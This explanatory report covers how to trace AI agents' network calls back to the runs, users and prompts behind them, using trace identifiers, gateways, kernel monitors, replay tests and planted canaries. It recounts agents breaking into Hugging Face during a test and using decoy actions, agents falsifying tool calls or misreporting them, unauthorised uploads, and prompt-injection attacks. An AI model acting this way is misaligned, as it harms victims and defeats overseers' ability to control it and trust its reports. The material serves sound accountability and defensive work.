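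*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, builds on this kind of identifier. The user's software, the agent and the service would each write their own records, and a shared trace identifier would link them without a central system. A sample record of an action contains the preceding event, the agent, the user it acted for, the target, the operation and the permission in force. Kuehlewind and Birkholz say W3C's format would need extending to include identity, delegation and permissions. When a request leaves the organisation, they also suggest replacing the list of earlier actors with an opaque value and keeping its key inside the organisation.

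### What agent software supports

Trace Context standardises the identifier but not the description of each operation. OpenTelemetry, the monitoring toolkit in CNCF's gateway example, has conventions for naming agent operations. According to TrueFoundry, a company that sells infrastructure for AI systems, these conventions cover creating and invoking an agent, planning, executing a tool, and the client and server sides of an MCP call. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists fields for the method, the protocol version and the address of a resource. In a trace viewer, R3's run could appear as an agent invocation, with the `delete_order` call beneath it and the MCP server's work beneath that.

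The conventions are not yet stable, so field names may still change. OpenTelemetry has moved them to their own repository, and Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they were still in development, with no public date for a stable version. An operator that keeps logs for years should store the version of the conventions with them, because a search for a new field name would miss entries that use the old one.

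In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the identifiers go into the message's `_meta` field. A final MCP proposal reserves three names there: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for additions by individual tracing products, and `baggage` for other named values. According to the proposal, the names are reserved because a library that added a prefix to `traceparent` would break both traces and log matching. The protocol's July 2026 revision includes these names. Operators who grouped an agent's calls by the old session identifier can use the trace identifier instead.

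The same revision requires clients to put the method and tool name in the HTTP headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so a gateway can log `tools/call` and `delete_order` without reading the message body. Servers must reject a message whose headers and body don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the release candidate (2026). But the trace identifier is in the body, under `_meta`, so a gateway that reads only headers will miss it unless the client also sends it as an HTTP header.

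The connection between the application and the agent needs the same support. Cole has proposed reserving the three names in the Agent Client Protocol, which connects user-facing programs with agents. This would let an auditor follow one trace from Chen's screen to the tool call.

A library that supports tracing may not produce a log. Kludex (2026) added tracing to MCP's official Python library, but the tracing records nothing until the developer configures OpenTelemetry. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* documentation, the official Ruby library leaves the three values unchanged, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds these values to outgoing tool calls itself.

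### Where the chain breaks

The trace often ends at a tool. An MCP server that receives the identifier in `_meta` may not copy it into the web request it sends to the order service. R3 can also run the command-line program curl, which adds no trace header unless the command includes one. Under W3C's processing model, a receiver that gets no identifier creates a new trace. The gateway's log would then contain a valid identifier that isn't linked to any user, and an auditor could mistake the gateway for the origin of the call. The gateway should record whether it received the identifier or created it.

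Tunnels cause a similar loss because they hide the trace header from the gateway. R3 could copy the header into its CONNECT request, but a tunnel may carry many calls for different users, and the gateway would log all of them under the first identifier.

When R3 starts a sub-agent, the harness has to pass on the trace and log R3 as the parent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a separate delegation record that lists the agent that gave authority, the agent that received it, the permitted actions and an expiry time. Such a record would connect a sub-agent's DELETE to Chen even if R3 had already stopped.

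R3 may place the deletion in a queue, where another program picks it up an hour later. The queued message must include the trace identifier, or the second program will start a new trace. If that program combines ten deletions into one call, the call has ten parents, but `traceparent` can identify only one. OpenTelemetry allows an operation to link to several others, so the operator's logs can record all ten parents, but the header that the gateway receives still can't.

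A scheduled task may have no recent request. If R3 deletes old orders every night at three, the originating request is the instruction that created the schedule, perhaps months earlier. The operator should store that request's identifier and author with the schedule and copy both into the log of each run. Because permissions can change after the schedule is created, Kuehlewind and Birkholz would record every grant, restriction and withdrawal, so that an auditor could work out what the agent was allowed to do on a given night.

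### Who vouches for the identifier?

An identifier that the agent supplies is unverified. R3 could send a value that belongs to R1, just as a client can forge an X-Forwarded-For header. The value would match R1's entries, so an auditor who trusted it would attribute R3's request to R1. W3C warns that attackers could forge identical trace identifiers and make monitoring data unusable.

The gateway can prevent this by tying the identifier to a login:

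1. The software that starts R3 gives it a credential of its own and registers the run, its host and Chen's request with the gateway.
2. R3 uses the credential for every connection to the gateway.
3. The gateway checks the credential and writes "R3" in the log itself, whatever name the request contains.
4. It compares the trace identifier with those registered for R3. If they don't match, it blocks the call or logs the supplied value in a separate field.

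This works only if R2 cannot read R3's credential. Two runs on the same host therefore need separate containers or user accounts, and the agents must not be able to access the software that registers runs.

The login is stronger evidence of which run made the call than of which request caused it. If R3 works for Chen and another user at the same time, both requests are registered, and R3 could attach either identifier to the DELETE by mistake. A signed transaction token stops R3 from inventing a request, but if R3 holds two tokens, it can still use the wrong one. The simplest remedy is to start a new run for each request, so that the run's login also identifies the request. Operators then have to start more runs, and this approach doesn't suit an agent that has to combine several people's requests.

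An operator can also check the agent's account against a record the agent didn't write. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Their system intercepts tool calls on the agent's host and compares them with the agent's own record. An intercepted call missing from the agent's record suggests a hidden action, and a call that appears only in the agent's record may be made up. An operator can use a gateway log to make the same comparison for network calls, except those answered with a stored response. Vispute and Kadam describe empirical validation as ongoing, and their work doesn't show how often agents misreport.

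### Does a gateway help or hurt?

A gateway is useful because all the calls pass through it. It records them with one clock and in one format, whichever service they go to, and its records outlast the containers that made the calls. Without it, an auditor would have to collect connection records from every host and match them with logs from every service, and some services would refuse to share theirs. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened. In that case, a gateway that terminates TLS still has the request it sent and the response it received.

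A gateway records only the identity it is given. If R2 and R3 log in under the same name from the same host, the operator still needs a record from the host to tell which of them made a call, just as it would without a gateway. Meanwhile, the service can no longer tell the operator's hosts apart by address. A gateway with one shared login and one shared API key therefore makes attribution harder for the service and gives the operator little beyond a central list of calls.

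"All calls" also means only those that reach the gateway. It excludes edits to local files, traffic on any route the firewall leaves open, and requests that another company's MCP server makes.

Each argument is right for a different design. If each run has a separate login, a gateway is better placed than any outside service to identify which run made a call, and the operator doesn't need the service's cooperation. If runs share a login, the reply is the stronger argument. An operator can find out which case applies by sending test calls through the gateway to a server it controls, then giving an auditor only the server's log. The share of calls that the auditor can trace to the correct run and request directly measures how well the matching works.

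## How can a network call be traced to the model output that caused it?

The gateway's entry for 14:03:07 contains R3's login, if R3 has its own, and the port of its connection. It doesn't contain the model output that called for the DELETE, or the text that led to that output. The runtime's log may contain the tool call, but if that call starts a script, the log omits what the script does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents' system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. In one run, an agent's log listed one action, code that looked up seven paper titles. That code connected to the bibliographic service Crossref 35 times.

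Monitoring software on the agent's host can record such events before the traffic reaches the gateway. How much its records prove depends on the claim:

| Claim | Example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| This process sent the call | A process of R3's sent the DELETE from port 40112 | The operating system's records of processes and connections: strong evidence, if nobody has tampered with them |
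| This model output preceded the call | At 14:03:07.150, R3 received a response that called `delete_order` | Captured model traffic with times: good evidence of order, but weaker when several outputs could match |
| This instruction caused the call | Without a sentence on a web page, R3 would not have deleted the order | A test of what the agent does without the sentence; records of the original run are not enough |

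### Watching the agent from the kernel

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or make a connection. eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run whenever one of these events occurs. The kernel accepts each small program only if it can verify that the program will finish and use memory safely.

An administrator can also attach eBPF programs to an encryption library's functions to read an agent's prompts before encryption and the model's responses after decryption. This requires no changes to the agent's software, and the gateway doesn't have to terminate TLS. Software that uses a different encryption library needs a different attachment point.

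Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combined the two kinds of monitoring. Their system uses three signals to link a model's response to later events on the host:

- **Process ancestry.** The monitor records which process started which, so it can trace a script's connection back to the agent.
- **Closeness in time.** It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response.
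- **Matching arguments.** It compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the values in later system calls.

A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether anything looks wrong.

To measure the slowdown, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with and without the monitor. The monitor added 3.4% to the time for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%.

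Zheng and colleagues tested the links only in case studies. In one, an agent followed a project's instructions to a web page with a hidden command, then sent the host's list of user accounts to an outside server. The monitor reduced 521 events to 37, from the opening of the page to the upload, and the second model identified an attack. The other two cases involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six agents that blocked one another's access to files. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but they did not measure how often the links were correct. Ancestry, timing and similar text can all point to a response unrelated to the call.

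### Telling R2 from R3

Suppose R2 and R3 run as separate processes on host 10.0.4.12 but share a gateway login, so the gateway's log doesn't show which of them made a call. A host monitor records which process opened the connection from port 40112, and that process's ancestry leads to R3.

The proxy complicates argument matching because the system call that opens R3's connection contains the gateway's address, 10.0.4.2, instead of api.example.com. Either the monitor must also read the CONNECT request that R3 writes, or the auditor must use port 40112 to join the monitor's record to the gateway's. If R3 reuses an open connection, the DELETE produces no new connection event, so the monitor must record data sent as well as connections opened.

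Argument matching also assumes that the host executes what the model wrote, but the resulting call can differ from the one the model specified. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, checked this assumption for 47,828 shell commands from 261 working sessions on Windows. Among commands that were long or contained double backslashes or embedded blocks of text, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% before they reached their program. When it merged double backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. On Linux, where Zheng and colleagues tested their monitor, commands arrived intact if the agent's software passed them directly to the shell, but some other agent software altered them.

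### Following delayed actions

R3 might write a clean-up script and schedule it to run an hour later. Cron, the system's scheduler, would then start the script. Cron is not a descendant of R3's process, and an hour is far outside a 500-millisecond window, so AgentSight's signals would not link the resulting DELETE to R3.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this with labels that stay attached to whatever the agent touches:

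1. When an agent sends a new prompt, the monitor gives a numbered label to the thread that sent it (a thread is one sequence of work within a process) and to its encrypted connection.
2. Any process that the labelled one starts inherits the label.
3. A file takes the label of the process that writes it, and passes it to a process that later opens or executes the file.
4. Network sockets, the endpoints through which programs exchange data, carry labels in a similar way.

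When cron runs R3's script, the label on the script leads back to R3's prompt. Each independent prompt gets a new label with a link to the previous one, so a long session doesn't become one chain.

Bao and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, five times each. Their monitor added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. In one of their two case studies, an agent created a scheduled job that gave an attacker remote control of the host an hour later. In the other, an agent session wrote an instruction into a file that a later session read and followed. In both cases, the monitor traced the activity back to the original session. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed these links, but they leave a side-by-side test to future work.

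They have not measured how often labels reach the wrong process or fail to reach the right one. In practice, a process could easily get the wrong label. For example, if a backup program opened R3's script, it could take on R3's label, and its next upload would then appear to result from Chen's request.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks less information. A process or file either has a marker connecting it to a monitored agent or doesn't. A marked process passes the marker to any process it starts and any file it writes, and processes that read those files get the marker too. When a marked process ends, its parent also receives the marker, even if the parent never used the results.

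The test used a prepared script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. Langfuse, a tool that records events reported by the agent's own software, could not trace the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two versions on each of two machines. These runs show that the result is repeatable for a known sequence, but they don't measure how accurate the system would be on an unfamiliar one.

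R2 and R3 would have identical markers, but Agent-Warden also records each step by which a marker spreads and builds a graph of these steps. If R2 and R3 were separate processes, an auditor could follow the graph from the scheduled script back to R3. The auditor couldn't tell from the graph which of R3's prompts led to the script, because Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts. It doesn't record network endpoints either, and it loses a file's marker if the host restarts or the kernel clears its in-memory record of the file.

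An administrator has to specify which processes are agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that this is hard to infer from behaviour. Two simple rules based on processes and connections also flagged every test program that behaved like an agent but called a non-AI service.

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it links events | Ancestry, timing, matching arguments | Numbered labels | Yes-or-no markers and a graph of how they spread |
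| Records prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records network connections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Added running time | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |
| Test of the links | Three case studies | Two case studies | One scripted scenario, repeated |
| Error rate of the links | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The running times come from different workloads. Agent-Warden's figure comes from an artificial loop that starts processes and handles files, so it doesn't show that the system would slow a working agent less than the other systems would.

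### When one process serves several runs

If an operator runs R2 and R3 as tasks within one process, ancestry can't separate them, and AgentSight would have to rely on timing and arguments. If R2 receives a model response every five seconds on average, at random times, the probability that one arrives in the 500 milliseconds before R3's call is about 10%. With 19 other runs like R2 in the process, the probability that at least one receives a response in that window is about 85%. Comparing arguments helps if only one response mentions order 4711, but not if several runs are making the same request.

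AgentLoupe can distinguish the runs if each has its own thread. However, many programs run several tasks on one thread, switching between them while they wait for replies. If R2 sends a prompt between R3's prompt and R3's DELETE, the shared thread could have R2's label when the DELETE goes out, and the record would attribute the call to the wrong run. Bao and colleagues' evaluation doesn't include this case. Agent-Warden deliberately shares one marker among all threads in a process.

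The simplest remedy is to give each run a separate process. Otherwise, the agent's software has to log the run and the trace identifier with every tool call.

### When a run has two users' instructions

Suppose Chen asks R3 for a refund at 14:02:00, and another user, Okafor, asks it to tidy up cancelled orders at 14:02:50, while it is still working on Chen's request. R3's next prompt to the model may contain both messages. A host monitor can show that this prompt and the model's response came before the DELETE, but not which message the model was acting on.

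Choosing the most recent request would be a guess. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that investigates a suspicious tool call by starting from the nearest earlier user request. With two users, this method would compare the DELETE with Okafor's request even if R3 was still working on Chen's. Starting a new run for each request also avoids this problem.

### When the prompt contains text from a web page

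Yao and colleagues designed their method to find the outside text behind an attack. A language model reads the agent's log and identifies the information the agent used for each decision. The method then checks each tool call against what the user's request allowed and traces any unauthorised calls to the page or email where they began.

In a test on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with records of 9,000 ordinary tool calls, the method found where the malicious text had entered in 94.17% of cases. A separate test on 100 attacks replaced the links between decisions with links between consecutive calls. Accuracy fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack steps recovered from 90% to 59%, because agents had mixed steps of the attack with steps of the user's task, so consecutive calls were often unrelated.

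The method depends on the agent's written reasoning, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return reasoning only in encrypted form, so it may also be unavailable.

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) instead scores how strongly each earlier event and sentence influenced an action. In a case study from the paper, the highest score went to an instruction, hidden in an email, to ignore the agent's previous instructions. These scores help an auditor choose which text to test.

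### Testing whether an instruction caused the call

Suppose R3 opened a web page that told it to delete duplicate orders, then deleted order 4711. The page may have caused the deletion, or R3 might have deleted the order anyway because of Chen's request. Even detailed logs don't show which. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that links model calls to tools and their effects. It claims that these links record the structure of a run, but not that they show why the model acted.

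Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. For example, Yang and colleagues had reference labels, mostly from human annotators, for 102 failed commands. According to the labels, the software between the model and the program was at fault in 56 of the failures, but a language model that read the logs attributed none of the 56 to that software.

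Pakhomov and Nijkamp's alternative is to restore the agent and its surroundings to a point before the decision, change only the text in question and let the agent continue. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test to block attacks while an agent is working. Before each tool call, it rewrites outside text to sound less like a command, keeps the earlier actions fixed and queries the model again. If the model no longer proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard treats the outside text as the cause and blocks the call.

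No attack from a fixed set succeeded against this defence. Attackers who adapted to it succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with one model and 9.8% with another. These figures measure how well the system blocks attacks, not how often it correctly identifies the cause of a call. In long travel-planning tasks, one model's calls varied so much between attempts that the system blocked legitimate ones, and the share of tasks completed fell by roughly 20%. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets outside text determine what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list in a file. If the list includes deleting an order, both the user and the list's author contributed to the deletion.

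The relevant decision may also come several steps before the call. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. His method reruns each step many times with the model and measures how often the outcome changes. The agent became committed to the outcome at the last step where a rerun can still change it. Shah tested the method on artificial examples with known causes, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

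For order 4711, the operator would need a copy of the order system, so that repeated runs don't delete real orders. It would also need the same version of the model and an accurate copy of R3's earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment and found that copies of the same state always behaved alike, but didn't always match the original run. They differed from it in 9 of the 24 states at a low rate of simulated tool failures and in 20 at a higher rate. The saved states had omitted the position in a sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences. The test didn't use a language model, which could add more variation. The operator should therefore first check that unchanged reruns match the original.

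Suppose R3 then deletes the order in 18 of 20 runs with the original page, but in only 1 of 20 when the sentence about duplicates is removed. That would be good evidence that the sentence made the deletion much more likely. Chen's request could still be a cause too, because R3 might never have opened the page without it.

Agents make some calls without any instruction to do so. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent had already retrieved the correct data. Without authorisation, it then uploaded the data to a public website to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

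## What can an affected outsider find out?

Host monitors and repeated runs require access to the operator's machines. The order service has only its own log entry for the DELETE. Its staff can complain to the operator, if they can identify it, but they may not get an answer. The vendor that hosts R3's model may also have records of what R3 was doing.

### What the service and the model vendor can each log

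Many operators run the agent's software themselves but send its prompts to a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes how this splits the evidence between the affected service and the vendor. The service can log what the agent does to it but has no access to the model calls. The vendor can log the prompt, response, time and customer account for every model call but can't observe what the agent's software does with a response.

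The vendor's log may contain a response that calls `delete_order` for order 4711, along with the prompt that led to it and the account that pays for the calls. An investigator could learn more from this than from the service's log, because the prompt probably includes Chen's request. But the vendor has no reason to single out this response, and it can't tell whether the deletion went ahead. The service can see that the order is gone but doesn't know which vendor to ask, and the vendor wouldn't recognize operator-17, the service's name for the customer.

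### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of its models' hacking ability and had not intended them to reach outside systems. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own accounts give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs. They break into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. |
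| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, contacts the company to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing yet connects this to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect their investigations. |
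| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without finding out who is responsible. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company had worked out the sequence of the attack, which credentials the agents had touched and which of their actions were decoys. It had also concluded that an autonomous agent system was at work, but it could not tell which model the agents used, or whether a vendor hosted it or the attacker ran it.

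On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal package proxy, a server from which the test agents were supposed to download software.

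None of these matches would have been conclusive alone. Several attackers can have the same stolen credentials or access to the same storage account. The hostname was more specific to OpenAI, but it could also have appeared because the same attackers had broken into OpenAI too. OpenAI could settle the matter because it had records of what its own agents had done.

OpenAI both ran the agents and supplied their models. If a customer had been running the agents, OpenAI would have had the model calls but probably not the alert or the files that led it to Hugging Face.

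In the attack on Hugging Face, the source addresses would have been a poor guide to who was responsible. According to Hugging Face's later summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents sent their outbound traffic from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to another company's customer. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Most victims can't count on obtaining an intermediary's logs.

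Account names could also have misled investigators. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, one as a relay and another to store data. An investigator who relied only on the name on such an account would have blamed someone uninvolved in the attack.

### Telling the agents apart afterwards

Knowing that the agents were OpenAI's was not enough to tell which run had taken which action. Many research workloads had shared one credential for the package proxy, so a record of that login would not have shown which agent used it. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, shortly before the intrusion.

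Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package proxy. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers had roughly 1,300 transcripts, each from a single run.

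To check how complete this collection was, they took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to match each one to the action in a transcript that produced it. They concluded that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant message activity. The actions recorded in the transcripts accounted for only a little over 90%, because most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity.

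The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the action times within the limits on time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified, though all the cases they found were small experiments.

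The agents had chosen their own names, which caused further confusion. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to a later agent that had varied the name of an earlier agent with the same task, PHASEONE10841.

### Tracing an agent with planted text

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly by luck. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a deliberate way to link a victim's evidence to a vendor's. It uses a canary, a distinctive piece of content that someone plants in order to see where it turns up. An authority, such as a law-enforcement agency or a company that has registered with the vendors, makes the request on the victim's behalf. If more orders kept disappearing after 4711, the method could work like this:

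1. The authority generates a random string, such as `ref-9c41e7d05ab2`.
2. The service adds the string to a text field in the order records that it returns to operator-17.
3. At 14:41:20, an agent using that account requests one of these records. The service logs the time.
4. The agent's software includes the record in its next prompt, so the string enters the model vendor's log.
5. The authority doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, so it sends the string and the time to every vendor that takes part.
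6. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around 14:41:20. (A session is a series of model calls by one agent.) One vendor finds the string and looks up the customer's account.
7. That vendor warns or suspends the customer, or gives the account details to the authority if the law allows it.

Some agents never contact the victim in a way that allows a reply. In that case, the authority can place the string in a file or on a page that the agent is likely to read next, and set an alert that records when something opens it.

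A gateway doesn't prevent this, because the string is part of the content and the vendor identifies its customer by account. But the search finds the session that read the string, which may not be the one that did the damage. R1, R2 and R3 share an address and an account at the order service, so R1 might be the run that requests the marked record. The vendor would then identify the right operator but the wrong run. If the operator gets access to the model through a reseller, the vendor's customer may be the reseller, and the authority would have to send it a second request.

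### How reliably a vendor could find the session

The simplest canary is an exact string. A semantic canary is a recognisable feature, such as a style of speech or a type of web page. The vendor detects it with a trained classifier. Such features also occur naturally, so the authority plants several, and the vendor reports a match only if it finds at least a set number of them.

The researchers tested both types on three kinds of agent. The table gives results for operators who did not interfere with incoming text. The cyber results come from the current version of the paper and the others from an earlier version.

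| Setting | Test material | Canaries planted | Needed for a match | Marked sessions found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, exact string | Artificial chats and forum threads from 42 scenarios | 1 | 1 | About 100% | About 0% |
| Conversation, semantic | Chats from the same scenarios | 20 | 7 | About 100% | About 1% |
| Web pages, semantic | 10,000 real pages, with about 7,000 unmarked pages to test for false matches | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | About 0% |
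| Cyber, semantic | 15 security exercises, with 150 unmarked sessions to test for false matches | 7 | 5 | 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers chose the detection threshold for the cyber test after seeing how different thresholds performed, so a new test might produce worse results. The current version of the paper also includes a larger conversation test, with 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. The vendor's search found nearly all the marked ones when it required few matches.

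Ordinary software can delete a canary unintentionally. Many web agents simplify a page before passing it to the model, and this step often deleted strings in the page's hidden code. Strings in the visible text survived rule-based clean-up almost intact, and each survived more than 60% of the time when a language model extracted the page's content.

At a vendor's scale, a small percentage of false matches is a serious problem. If a million sessions fell within the search window, a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false matches, and a rate of 3.8% would produce 38,000. Even if none of the 7,000 unmarked web pages matched, the true rate could be as high as about 0.04%, or some 430 sessions in a million. (When a test finds no cases, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence.)

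Requiring a session to contain more canaries quickly reduces false matches. If each of nine features occurred by chance in 0.5% of sessions, independently of the others, about 880 sessions in a million would contain at least two, and fewer than one in ten million would contain at least four. But real features often occur together, and the paper acknowledges that their individual frequencies don't show how often they do. Requiring more canaries also makes the vendor miss more marked sessions. The researchers therefore intend the search to produce a ranked list for staff to review, not to trigger automatic penalties.

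A long random string avoids most of this difficulty because it is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session by accident. Searching for one also takes little compute. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching the tokens, the numbered units in which models process text, was about twice as fast as searching the characters. The vendor would need to search only the sessions from the time window, however large its full log is. A window of a million sessions would be about 77 times as large as the biggest test, but the vendor could divide the search among many machines.

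The July investigation offers some practical support for searching by exact string. The experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI found 1,196 of the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues by searching for a folder name and prefix that the agents used in their messages. This text served the same purpose as a canary, although nobody had planted it as one.

### Operators who don't want to be found

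An operator can alter incoming text before the model reads it. In the researchers' tests, this made exact strings much less reliable. Semantic canaries survived more often, and both types worked better when they were part of content the agent needed for its task. Attempts to remove them often made the agent worse at that task, although how much worse varied between tests. Detection fell further when the operator knew which features to expect.

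These tests used small models and a few ways of altering text. They suggest that evasion has drawbacks, but they don't show how often a vendor would identify a determined operator.

### When a canary can't help

If an operator runs the model on its own machines, no vendor has a log to search. The researchers argue that even capable attackers often depend on hosted models. Their examples include an espionage campaign against about thirty targets in which, according to Anthropic, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code. But an attacker could also run its own model. Hugging Face did this to analyse the July intrusion, running GLM-5.2 on its own servers after commercial vendors' safeguards had blocked its requests.

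The method also depends on vendors taking part, searching honestly, not warning the customer, and keeping prompts long enough for a request to arrive. If a vendor has deleted the relevant prompts, an empty result doesn't clear its customers. A vendor would also have to search its own internal tests, because the July agents were not working for a customer and a search limited to customer accounts would have missed them.

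R3 needed only one request to delete order 4711. If it did nothing else, the service would have no chance to plant a canary afterwards. But the researchers' definition also allows text that the agent has already received, provided it is long enough to be unique within the time window. R3 probably read the order before deleting it. If the service had put a random reference in every record it returned, and logged which reference it sent in response to each request, the authority could ask vendors to search for the one that R3 received.

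That preparation would also make ordinary reading traceable, which increases the risk of misuse. A company could plant text on its website to find out which journalists or competitors send agents to read it, and a government could do the same with a document it wanted to suppress. The proposal allows only registered authorities to request a search and requires vendors to authenticate requests and keep them open to audit. These rules limit who can ask, but someone still has to decide which reasons justify identifying a user.

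A correct match can also point to the wrong person. Anyone who finds the string could copy it into an email that someone else's agent will read. The victim's own staff could also cause a match by accident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, so if its logs had contained a canary, the vendor would have found it in Hugging Face's own session. A narrow time window excludes such sessions only if they happen after the window ends. Before acting, the vendor should therefore check whether the session also contains the harmful action, such as a call to delete an order.

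### What an ordinary abuse report can do

The order service can also send an abuse report to whoever holds 203.0.113.10. The report should include the address, port 51734, the time (14:03:07 UTC), the account and the request. If a cloud provider holds the address, it can forward the report to its customer. The operator can then find the matching connection in its gateway's log and trace it to R3 and Chen.

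*Who Owns This Agent?* gives address-based identification little credit because agents can change addresses and use proxies, so an address identifies a hosting company at best. The objection is fair when the operator is hiding. But an operator that sends all its agents' traffic through a fixed gateway, keeps good logs and wants to know what went wrong can learn more from an abuse report than a vendor could from a canary.

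| | Abuse report | Canary request |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The address holder and the operator | An authority and the model vendor |
| Can it work after a single harmful act? | Yes, while the logs exist | Only if the agent received unique text and the vendor still has the prompt |
| Does it work if the operator hosts the model? | Yes | No |
| What it can identify | The operator, and from its logs the run and the originating request | The vendor's customer account and the session that read the text |
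| How it can mislead | The address may belong to an uninvolved intermediary | The session may belong to another run or to someone who copied the text |

In the July incident, an abuse report about traffic from the sandbox would have gone to a company whose customer was also a victim. The company's logs could still have helped to trace the agents, as the logs Hugging Face recovered did. A service that reports abuse should therefore ask the recipient to preserve its records of both incoming and outgoing connections, even if the recipient denies any part in the attack.

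## Can the logs be relied on as evidence?

If the order service complains about the deletion of order 4711, most of the evidence that R3 was responsible will come from the operator's records of its own agents. The operator may prefer another explanation, for example that Chen deleted the order by hand. The IETF's *EP Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft about actions that an agent requests through a gateway, says that an auditor, business partner, insurer or regulator may need to establish the facts months later.

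Anyone relying on the gateway's log as evidence has to ask whether it is complete, whether each entry was true when the gateway wrote it, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether somebody other than the operator can check these things. A log can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others.

### Missing and false entries

A gateway logs only the calls that pass through it, and it can lose some of those entries, for instance when a disk fills up or the log server stops responding. If the operator sets the gateway to hold each call until its entry is stored, a logging fault stops the agents. Otherwise, the calls continue and the log has a gap. Holding calls is safer for deletions and payments. The gateway should also write one entry before it forwards a call and another when the response arrives. If it crashes in between, the log will still have an entry for the call, such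 as a DELETE, though the result will be unknown.

Gaps in a log are hard to measure from the log alone. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI's transcripts from the July 2026 intrusion were missing almost a tenth of the agents' message activity. They could do this only because the messages had survived separately.

Entries can also be wrong from the start. The gateway observes R3's address, the method, the path and the response code, but it may copy the request identifier from R3 and the user's name from the application. Suppose R3 uses a login that the operator's register assigns to R2. The gateway will then write "R2" beside every order R3 deletes, and protecting the log afterwards won't correct the name. An auditor can at least see which values to doubt if the log format marks each one as observed, verified or supplied by the agent.

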